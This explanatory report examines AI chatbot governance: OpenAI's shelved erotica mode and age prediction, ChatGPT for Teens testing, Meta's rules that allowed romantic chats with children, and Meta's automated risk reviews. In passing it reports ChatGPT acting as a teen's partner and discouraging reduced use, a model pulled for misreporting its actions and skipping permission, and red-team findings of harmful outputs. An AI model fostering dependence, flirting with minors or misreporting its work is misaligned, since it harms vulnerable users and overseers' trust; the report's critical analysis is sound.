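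This is a serious argument. Bookshops sell erotic fiction, and adults who want it from a chatbot can get it from smaller companies that attract less scrutiny than OpenAI. If they go there instead, a ban in ChatGPT does little to protect them. Nobody has shown that erotic chats harm healthy adults, and the research linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness cannot establish which causes the other.

The comparison with films is weakest on dependence, because a chatbot replies, can remember a user's preferences and is available every night, while a film ends after two hours. OpenAI employees listed compulsive use, emotional dependence, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships as risks, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. Adults can accept a risk they understand, but OpenAI could not have told them how large the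 risk of dependence was.

OpenAI planned to train the chatbot to discourage exclusive attachment and encourage friendships with people. That is hard to combine with role play in which the user asks for a devoted lover. OpenAI could have allowed explicit scenes in fiction without offering a companion that remembers the relationship between conversations. Altman's argument about freedom fully supports allowing explicit fiction, but it supports offering such a companion much less, because a person who has become dependent chooses less freely.

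### How age prediction works

Any version of the feature needed a way to keep minors out. In *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025), OpenAI announced a system for estimating users' ages and admitted that even the best such systems would sometimes struggle. OpenAI began rolling the system out worldwide in January 2026.

The age-prediction system is a classifier that uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and the age the person gave. If the classifier indicates that an account may belong to a minor, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, among other things. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company will apply the safer settings whenever it lacks information or confidence about someone's age. Adults who are wrongly restricted can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona,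 an identity-verification service.

At one stage, the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI estimated internally that roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would give about 12 million of them the adult version. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI responded that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

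Many of those 12 million would never have asked for erotica. But teenagers who wanted it could lie about their age or borrow a parent's account, so the error rate among them was probably higher than 12%.

Some reports instead give an error rate of about 10% across all users, which is much less informative. If one user in ten is a minor, a useless system that classed everyone as an adult would have the same error rate. To judge the system, outsiders need to know both how many minors it treats as adults and how many adults it treats as minors.

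Classifiers like this usually give each account a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it treats the user as a minor. A stricter threshold lets fewer minors through but restricts more adults. The table shows an invented example with 100 million minors and 900 million adults. It assumes the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart.

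| Minors treated as adults | Number of minors | Adults treated as minors | Number of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 million | 5% | 44 million |
| 12% | 12 million | 9% | 83 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 20% | 177 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 43% | 388 million |

In this example, cutting the share of minors misclassified as adults from 12% to 1% keeps out 11 million more minors and restricts another 305 million adults. Those adults can send a selfie to verify their age, but some will refuse to give one to a company, and others will switch to a competitor. Engineers can reduce both errors at once only by finding better signals of age.

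For erotica alone, OpenAI could more simply have left the general threshold where it was and asked everyone who switched the feature on for proof of age. A minor would then have to get past two checks, and only adults who wanted erotica would be inconvenienced. Altman's promise of erotica for "verified adults" suggested this approach, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the plan relied on age prediction rather than firm identity checks. Requiring proof of age creates a privacy risk, because a leak could connect people's identities with their sexual interests, but it still seems the better choice when there are millions of children to keep out.

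### Why OpenAI held the feature back

OpenAI kept working on the project for about two months after the January meeting, so the council's objections alone did not stop it. Some employees also doubted that erotica fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity.

OpenAI had spent years training its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it difficult to make them produce it reliably. Models trained on sexual material also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. The company was also struggling to block scenes of child abuse or sex without consent while allowing other sexual content. Together with the errors in age prediction, these problems justified a delay even if one fully accepted Altman's argument about freedom.

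Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. The Next Web suggests that this objection may have been decisive. TechSpot, a technology news site, connects the investors' worries with the recent scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to undress others in pictures.

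OpenAI was also changing its strategy. It dropped its video generator, Sora, the same week it shelved the erotica plan. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) explains that executives wanted to end such "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT and coding tools.

OpenAI publicly cited its priorities in early March and the need for research in late March. The second explanation closely resembles what the council had said in January. The order of events suggests that the advisers' argument prevailed only after the business case had weakened, but most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published the internal discussions. The true reason affects when the feature might return. OpenAI could bring it back when it needs the revenue if it stopped for strategic reasons, or once the filters work if it stopped because they were faulty. Only the research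 explanation commits OpenAI to studying dependence first, and such a study would take many months.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy at OpenAI, had opposed the feature. The company fired her in early January 2026, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised, as TechSpot reports.

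The public evidence does not show who is right. The timing is equally consistent with OpenAI using a complaint to remove a critic and with an unrelated disciplinary case. Either way, the plan lost a senior internal opponent in the same month that OpenAI told its advisers it would go ahead. Colleagues who suspected a connection, rightly or wrongly, may have become more reluctant to object to a launch.

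### Advice without a veto

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that members advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and that OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions. The council can therefore neither approve nor block a launch. By January, Altman had publicly promised the feature, so the members' advice could more easily influence how OpenAI built it than whether it did.

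Advisers without a veto can still put pressure on a company. OpenAI gains credibility from having respected experts on its council, and it loses some of that credibility if the public learns that they all opposed a product. In this case, the public learned of the council's opposition because people talked to the Wall Street Journal. If they had kept quiet, OpenAI could have launched the feature and truthfully said that it had consulted its council.

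OpenAI has good reasons not to give such a group a veto. Its members see only part of the evidence, carry no legal responsibility for the product and lose nothing by rejecting a useful one. OpenAI could still strengthen the council by consulting its members before announcing a sensitive feature, letting them publish their opinion and answering their objections in writing before launch.

Internal test results can influence launch decisions more than expert judgement. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in September 2026 because it had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking for permission. Managers could compare that model with its predecessor, but the council was warning about a product with no earlier version, so it could offer only expert judgement about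 what might happen.

Sara Johansen, one of the original members, now works at OpenAI. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives her title as head of mental health and well-being product policy. In that job she can influence a feature from the start of its design, but she is less free to criticise it in public.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI shelved the erotica but kept developing the protections for minors. On 18 August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, filters and instructions for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, reports on more than 4,000 test prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. The group rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

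ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, before and after the launch. It did worse when testers implied a relationship without naming one. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to the chatbot too much, it replied that the tester didn't have to stop. A filter for sexual content can miss the attachment that worried OpenAI's advisers, even if it blocks sexual content well.

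After the launch, ChatGPT's help for teenagers in distress improved in some ways and worsened in others. In replies to 201 prompts that psychiatrists had identified as calling for a crisis resource, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The two rounds of tests took place weeks apart, so some of this may be due to a change in the underlying model rather than the teen settings. In one conversation, a tester posing as a teenager described hearing voices after four days without sleep. ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred, because OpenAI was collecting ratings for a new version.

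The same project included the test in which parents received no alerts about conversations on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI later told Common Sense Media that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, which weakens the result, but others had been linked for longer. Two accounts that testers used for weeks did produce four alerts, one of which arrived three days late.

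The findings on age prediction are the most relevant to the erotica plan. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They wrote about puberty, middle school and locker combinations, and stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched an account to the teen settings.

A few staged accounts cannot establish the error rate for all minors. The classifier also has little history to use for new accounts, though OpenAI had promised to apply the safer settings in that situation. If each account had a 12% chance of escaping detection, three in a row would escape less than once in 500 attempts, so the error rate for new accounts registered as adult is probably much higher than 12%. If OpenAI had launched erotica with age prediction as the only barrier, a 13-year-old could probably have reached it by entering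 a false date of birth.

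## Meta's rules for chatbots that talk with children

Until August 2025, the written rules at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children. A chatbot that did this would have passed a test based on those rules.

### What the rules allowed

The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide what counted as acceptable when they built and trained Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the other chatbots on its apps. Reuters reviewed the document and published its findings on 14 August 2025 in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*,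 which carried the Reuters report.

The standards permitted romantic or sensual conversation with a child. They also let a chatbot comment on how attractive a child was, and one of the approved examples concerned an eight-year-old. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but this limit did not mention teenagers. Other sections allowed Meta AI to write false claims about living people if it labelled the claims as untrue, and to argue that one race was less intelligent than another, despite a general ban on hate speech.

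When Reuters asked about the document in early August, Meta confirmed that it was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were wrong and conflicted with the company's policies, which he said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

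If Stone was right, Meta had two sets of rules that contradicted each other, and the people training its chatbots were using the one that allowed the conversations. The passage may have been a drafting mistake, and a lawyer or an ethicist may have signed such a long document without reading every example, so the approvals don't prove that each department considered the passage and accepted it. But several departments reviewed the document without removing the passage. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, announced an investigation into who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force, and demanded every version of the document.

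### How companies write and use behaviour rules

Rules for a chatbot usually start with categories, such as self-harm, medical advice or romance. For each category, policy staff collect messages users might send, then write examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. Microsoft's guidelines for conversations with distressed users have a similar structure.

Meta's standards covered pictures as well as text. One group of entries dealt with three requests for sexualised images of a famous singer. The chatbot had to refuse two outright but could deflect the third by producing a harmless picture instead. The document showed that picture next to one labelled unacceptable.

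In the invented example of the evening check-in, an entry might look like this if the company decided to admit teenagers.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | Emotional attachment, users under 18 |
| Example message | A 14-year-old writes that she thinks about the chatbot all day |
| Acceptable reply | Friendly, reminds her that it is a program, asks about people she enjoys being with |
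| Unacceptable reply | Tells her that it thinks about her too |
| Note for graders | Warmth is fine, but any claim to return her feelings fails |

Contractors use entries like this to write example replies, which engineers train the chatbot to imitate. Graders can also score the chatbot's own replies against the entries, both to provide reward signals in training and to evaluate the chatbot offline before a launch. Some of this work involves real conversations. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that contract workers who review people's chats to improve Meta's AI say users share private details too readily, including their real names.

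Borderline examples matter most because graders don't need a manual to judge an obviously good or appalling reply. When the manual doesn't cover a reply, a grader will compare it with the most similar example, so one badly chosen "acceptable" example can lead graders to accept many similar replies. Meta noted in the standards that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That is a reasonable way to define a minimum, but if graders can only pass or fail a reply, a barely tolerable one gets the same mark as a good one, and training on those marks doesn't favor the better reply.

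### Why a compliance test can't reveal a bad rule

Suppose testers pose as 14-year-olds in 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and collect one reply from each. The table shows how graders would mark the same replies under two rules.

| Type of reply | Number | Rule that allows romance | Rule that forbids romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 850 | Pass | Pass |
| Romantic | 140 | Pass | Fail |
| Sexually explicit | 10 | Fail | Fail |
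| **Failure rate** | | **1%** | **15%** |

Under the first rule, the company sees a failure rate of 1% and may conclude that the chatbot is nearly ready. A larger test would not bring that figure closer to 15%. Checking whether graders agree would not reveal the problem either, because two people who apply the same clear rule will both pass the romantic replies. If engineers train the chatbot to replace explicit replies with romantic ones, the failure rate falls to zero, but 150 of the 1,000 teenagers get a romantic reply.

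Meta had at least two warnings about its chatbots' behaviour before it changed its standards for them. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages. A red-team report dated 6 June 2025, later shown in court, gave a failure rate of 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, according to Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a summary of an Axios story. Like other red-team results, this figure does not show how often the chatbots failed in ordinary use. It also measured violations of Meta's own content policies, so any reply those policies allowed would have passed. The passages on romance with children stayed in the standards until Reuters asked about them, two months after the red-team report.

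Meta's public reports on Facebook and Instagram, which estimate the prevalence of posts that break the company's own standards, have a related weakness. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, testified that the reports assess the company's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems are. The judge accepted this point in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

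Companies need people to question the rules themselves to find bad ones. They can ask red teamers to record every reply that disturbs them, whether or not it breaks a rule, and give graders a way to dispute rules. They can also show the most difficult rules to child psychologists or teachers who had no part in writing them. Publishing the rules lets far more people review them. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so outsiders can object to a rule before they see its effects, while Meta kept its standards confidential. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, understood the secrecy but found it frustrating, because such documents are some of the best evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave.

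### Users' posts and a product's own words

Meta had written rules for users' posts for many years, and parts of its chatbot standards resemble them. For example, the standards allowed violent images that showed punches and kicks but not death or gore. A limit like that can make sense for posts because removing a post silences somebody, so a platform may leave up material it dislikes.

That argument is much weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own system writes the reply. A chatbot that declines to flirt with a 14-year-old doesn't suppress anyone's speech. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling content is different from producing it. She thought the legal questions were still open but the moral and technical difference was clear.

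Strict rules for chatbots also have drawbacks. A teenager may need a frank answer about puberty or an abusive boyfriend, and a chatbot that avoids every mention of sex will not give one. Rule writers therefore have to distinguish giving information about sex and relationships from taking part in a romance, which is harder than banning a subject. But children lose very little that they need when a chatbot refuses to play their romantic partner.

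The distinction also matters in court. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice avoided suing Meta as a publisher and instead accused it of misconduct in designing and maintaining its own products. The judge refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because they would have affected how the company displayed users' content and would probably have violated Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. He ordered changes to the chatbots without raising either objection.

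### What safety staff advised in early 2024

Meta released its AI characters, chatbots designed for companionship, in early 2024. Safety staff had objected to romantic uses by January 2024, according to internal messages that New Mexico obtained for its lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages, which became public in January 2026.

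Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that it was neither advisable nor defensible to market a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because they sexualised minors.

In February, an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to prevent adults from using underage characters for romance. He seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis on the second point. But according to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public case based on choice and non-censorship. Those principles come from arguments about people's speech, and they support letting adults have racier conversations more than they support romance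 for teenagers.

In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The same exchange includes a reference to work on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned in an email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that.

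Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. He said that even those showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage characters for romance. The February message supports him on both points. In the reply Reuters reported, he did not address the parental controls or the romance chatbots for minors.

None of the messages in the filing came from Zuckerberg. They are other employees' accounts of what he wanted, selected by the state that was suing his company. They are still fairly good evidence that he had more authority than the safety staff, who could advise and argue. Employees on both sides of the dispute treated his decision as final. The timing is less clear because Reuters dates the release only to early 2024. The January objections may have come just weeks before it, and the March exchange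 may have come after it.

### Limits on teenagers' access and the New Mexico judgment

After the Reuters report, Meta blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* (2025), Senator Edward Markey urged the company to go further and bar minors from its chatbots until it could show they were safe. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions while it created a new version. This was a stronger safeguard than the parental controls its staff had requested two years earlier.

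The trial dealt mainly with Facebook and Instagram. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer told the jury the company had deceived nobody and had repeatedly warned families that harmful content gets past its safeguards. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance by harming young people's mental health and exposing them to sexual exploitation. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he ordered the company to pay another $567 million.

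Neither decision settled the dispute over what Zuckerberg had done about the AI characters. Biedscheid's findings of fact cover chatbots in one paragraph, which cites an expert's testimony that adults and adolescents could misuse them for sexualised conversations. His order requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor.

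Meta spent much of the trial explaining that teenagers often get around its age checks and safety tools, yet it expressed surprise that they did not use chatbots as intended. Biedscheid was unimpressed, and wrote that mischievous or malicious use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". A launch review should also assume that teenagers will use the product in these ways.

The order is due to last five years and applies only in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal, and Huamani and Schuettler report that the company has no deadline for introducing the measures. Enforcement will also depend on knowing who is a minor. When Meta suspects that a user is under 18 but can't estimate the exact age, it must treat the user as a minor until the user proves otherwise. Later in August, the company agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states over addictive features and children's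 data (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

### Testing rivals through fake teenage accounts

In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had also been studying how competitors' chatbots treated teenagers. Hundreds of contractors created accounts with false ages under 18 on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. They sent prompts and images about subjects such as suicide, sex and drugs and copied the replies into spreadsheets. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that the three companies did not know about the project, which was still active on 21 April 2026. One round in August 2025, the month of the Reuters report, used more than 45,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*.

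Meta called the project routine safety work. In *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, Ticong (2026) notes that the fake accounts and messages imitating distress raised questions about how far a company should go in probing its competitors. For instance, the messages could have set off safety alerts at the other companies and taken up reviewers' time. The companies could prevent this by agreeing on test accounts in advance, but a company that knows about a test can prepare for it.

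Comparing a chatbot with its competitors can expose a bad rule that a compliance test misses. If three other chatbots refuse to flirt with a 14-year-old and the company's own chatbot agrees, someone will probably ask why the company's rules allow it. This works only if the graders look at what the chatbots said. If they mark every reply against the company's rules, a competitor's refusal and the company's flirtation both pass. Comparison also can't reveal a fault that the whole industry shares, and a company that relies on it may settle for being no worse than the others.

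Outside researchers can test chatbots without relying on any company's rules. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots in long conversations between May and June 2026, using the harms named in Canada's online safety law as their standard. About a third of their attacks ended with a chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. Given the same request, Gemini supplied harmful content, Anthropic's Claude refused every version, ChatGPT fell in between, and Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start.

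## Meta's automated risk reviews

In spring 2025, a few months before Reuters exposed its chatbot rules, Meta began automating its launch reviews. Allyn and Bond (2025) saw internal documents and reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, that most updates would no longer go to the staff who considered how they could cause harm. Meta describes the new programme, Risk Review, as an aid to its experts. Several former employees fear that it will let harmful products out faster.

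### The privacy order behind the reviews

Meta cannot abolish all its reviews, because a US order makes some of them compulsory. In 2019, the government accused the company, then called Facebook, of misleading users about who could obtain their data. Facebook settled, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then imposed new duties on the company in *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Before introducing any new or modified product, service or practice, the company must assess the risks to users' personal information and the safeguards against them. It must also record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

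A product that presents a material risk needs a fuller written report. The order's examples include products that have never had a privacy review, products for minors, and material changes in how the company uses people's information. In the report, the company must list any safeguards it knew about but did not adopt, and explain why.

The passage on product reviews does not require people to conduct them. It also covers only risks to personal information, so Meta can comply without considering whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it. In Meta's own reviews, assessors also looked for harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content.

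Reviews by people had problems too. An outside assessor examined Meta's privacy programme from October 2020 to April 2021 and found the foundations in place but substantial work still to do, according to the FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing anything new or modified until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. The public version of the order redacts the findings on product reviews, so outsiders have no human error rate to compare with the automated system's.

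### From human approval to self-certification

The table compares the earlier process with the one that Allyn and Bond describe.

| Step | Earlier process | Process reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the project | Product team presents it to risk assessors | Product team completes a questionnaire |
| Finding risks | Assessors debate possible harm and misuse | An AI system usually gives an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements |
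| Review by a person | The default | Only for some projects, such as those with new risks |
| Permission to launch | Assessors must approve | Product team confirms that it has met the requirements |

Under the earlier process, an assessor with doubts could delay an update by withholding approval. Now the product team decides whether to ask for a manual review, according to the internal documents. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

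Meta plans to automate up to 90% of all its risk assessments. That percentage counts a new chatbot the same as a redesigned button, so it does not show how much of the risk to users will go without human review. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the change, described it as automating reviews and giving product teams more say in 90% of cases. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a separate plan for content moderation. The launch-review changes may affect users in the European Union less, because Meta's Irish headquarters keeps oversight of products there under stricter laws.

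### Meta's account of the programme

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. The internal documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, youth risk and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts can be true, because even a product for teenagers has low-risk changes, such as a new font, and the dispute is over who decides which changes are low-risk.

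Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account at an online event held by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would initially cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. But he said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" because people write the rules in advance and software applies them. For example, the software could apply standard data-deletion rules to a new product before a final human review. Issues that the automated review flags or does not cover go to a person.

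Under this arrangement, people control the rules but not necessarily each launch. If the software lists requirements, the product team confirms it has met them, and nobody else looks at the project, the software has in effect approved it. Sherman's example ends with a human review, but most projects would not get one under the process described in the internal documents.

Protti described the process more fully in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* in March 2026. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans product proposals for possible problems, including gaps in the code, before testing begins. In most cases, AI does a "first pass" and experts double-check the result, but Protti wants manual processes to be the fallback rather than the default.

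These two statements are compatible if the double-check is short. If Meta carried out 30,000 reviews a year, automated 27,000 of them and had a specialist spend ten minutes checking each automated one, the checks would take 4,500 hours, the work of fewer than three full-time employees. In ten minutes, a specialist can spot a missing deletion rule but can seldom work out how a stalker might use a new feature.

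Protti writes that the programme delivers "dramatically better outcomes". His only figure is the number of reviews, and he publishes no error rate, no comparison with the earlier reviews and no example of a risk that the system caught. His description of how the tool works has better support, since Sherman and the documents seen by NPR also describe software that identifies risks and requirements. Nobody outside Meta can check his claims that the tool finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently.

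However, both claims are plausible, because early findings are easier to act on and software applies the same rule no matter how many forms it has reviewed that day. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality needs to use more AI, as long as people check it.

Meta also argues that automation frees its experts for difficult cases, but this depends on keeping enough experts. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could handle routine work. The cuts affected more than 100 people, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. So when automation saved time, Meta responded at least partly by cutting staff rather than by examining hard cases more thoroughly.

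Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), who work at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that an AI model trained on past reviews will copy their standards. If Meta once approved chatbots that flirted with children, they argue, the model will learn to approve similar products. They also argue that AI can't identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns.

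The second argument is overstated, because a capable language model given a product plan can identify possible harms that appear on no company form, perhaps more of them than a tired reviewer would. The first argument is stronger, because a model can identify a risk and still rate it acceptable if the company always has. Meta has not disclosed how much it relies on models trained on past decisions and how much on written rules. Its chatbot standards showed that written rules don't remove the problem.

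### How a new risk can look routine

Meta's division of labour between software and experts works only if the software or the product team identifies a new case as new. If both classify a new risk as a familiar one, the experts will not see it.

In a hypothetical example, a social media company plans a feature that will let its chatbot draw on everything a user has told it. Until now, the chatbot has started each conversation afresh, although the company stored old chats so that users could reread them. The product team completes the questionnaire honestly.

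| Question | Team's answer | Automated response |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature collect a new kind of data? | No, we already store the chats | No action |
| Can users delete the data? | Yes, in the settings | Delete within the standard period |
| Who else can see it? | No other users | Apply the standard access controls |
| Is the feature aimed at minors? | No, it is for all users | No action |
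| Will it affect advertising? | Not at launch | Submit a new form if this changes |

The team meets the requirements and launches the feature a week later. All its answers were true, but the people who wrote the form were thinking of features that store and display data, so they asked about collection, access and deletion. The memory feature changes how the chatbot uses the data. It might infer from scattered remarks that a woman is pregnant, then mention it while her mother is borrowing the phone. Although the feature isn't aimed at 15-year-olds, "all users" includes them, and it might help one keep count of the meals she has skipped since Monday.

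The company could add a question to the form about what the chatbot infers from old conversations, but somebody has to think of it first. If nobody does until the feature has hurt people, the new question will help only with similar features launched later.

Software could also compare each proposal with past ones and send the most unusual to a person. This might not catch the memory feature, because its description resembles those of saved searches and viewing history, which the company has approved many times. A language model could look for harms the questionnaire doesn't cover, and would probably identify the borrowed phone. But it can generate a possible harm for almost any feature, and the remaining experts could not look into them all.

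The product team is not well placed to fill the gap. It may sincerely see memory as a small improvement to an existing chatbot. After a dozen questionnaires, its members also know which answers lead to a meeting and a later launch, so they have a reason to settle doubtful points in favour of "no action".

Under the FTC order, Meta would probably have to write the fuller report for such a feature, because the order covers material changes in the use of personal information even if the company collects nothing new. EPIC raised a similar issue about a real change. Meta launched generative AI features across its apps in September 2023, and in October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements. EPIC argued that this required a comprehensive risk assessment under FTC oversight, though its letter does not show that Meta failed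 to assess the change.

Teams can also answer a risk questionnaire honestly and be wrong. Messenger Kids, Facebook's messaging app for children under 13, was supposed to let them talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC found that coding errors in 2018 and 2019 had let some children join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts. In one case, the app didn't check whether everyone a child selected for a group chat was approved to talk to the others. If the team had filled out a questionnaire on whether children could talk to unapproved contacts, it would probably have answered no in good faith. In its response to the FTC, Meta described two technical errors that it had disclosed. The errors happened before both the 2020 order and the automated reviews, so they are evidence about the limits of self-assessment but not about Risk Review.

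Automation can help with this kind of fault. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies Meta's privacy requirements at the point where programs access data. Such controls could keep a chatbot's memories out of the advertising system even if an engineer made a mistake elsewhere, but someone must first decide that the memories don't belong there.

### What an audit would have to sample

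Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. It has not published how it selects them or what it finds. To see what outsiders would need to know, suppose that a company reviews 30,000 projects a year, that 300 of them involve a serious new risk, and that the company sends 3,000 of the projects to human reviewers.

| | Serious new risk | No serious new risk | Total |
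|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 240 | 2,760 | 3,000 |
| Decided automatically | 60 | 26,940 | 27,000 |

The company could truthfully report that 99.8% of its automated decisions were correct, even though the system had missed a fifth of the serious new risks. To calculate the share missed, auditors have to sample both the projects that reached a person and those that didn't, because all 60 misses are in the second group.

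They also need a large sample. If they pick 100 automated decisions at random, they have an 80% chance of finding no misses. They need about 1,300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 5,500 to estimate the number of misses to within 50%.

Auditors can find more misses by sampling the projects most likely to contain them. Suppose 2,000 of the automated decisions concern chatbots, minors or sensitive data and account for 40 of the 60 misses. A sample of 1,000 from this group would turn up about 20 misses, compared with about two in a random sample of the same size from all the decisions. The auditors would still have to check some of the other 25,000 decisions, because a new risk may appear in a category that nobody considers dangerous.

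Auditors need time to try the product itself, and they should reach their own verdict before seeing the system's. Rereading the questionnaires is not enough, since a second reader of the memory form would agree with every automated response. Two human teams should also review some of the same projects independently. Each team will catch some risks that the other missed, which gives the company a human error rate to compare with the software's. Auditors should look for changes made without a form, such as a new model behind an existing chatbot, and check months later whether the products they approved have hurt anyone.

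The FTC order already provides part of this for privacy. Every quarter, Meta must give an outside assessor a list of all its privacy review decisions. The assessor could draw a random sample from this list. The assessor reports to the FTC every two years, must describe the sampling and testing behind its findings, and may not rely mainly on statements from Meta's managers. The reports do not have to cover dependence, bad advice or other harms unrelated to personal information.

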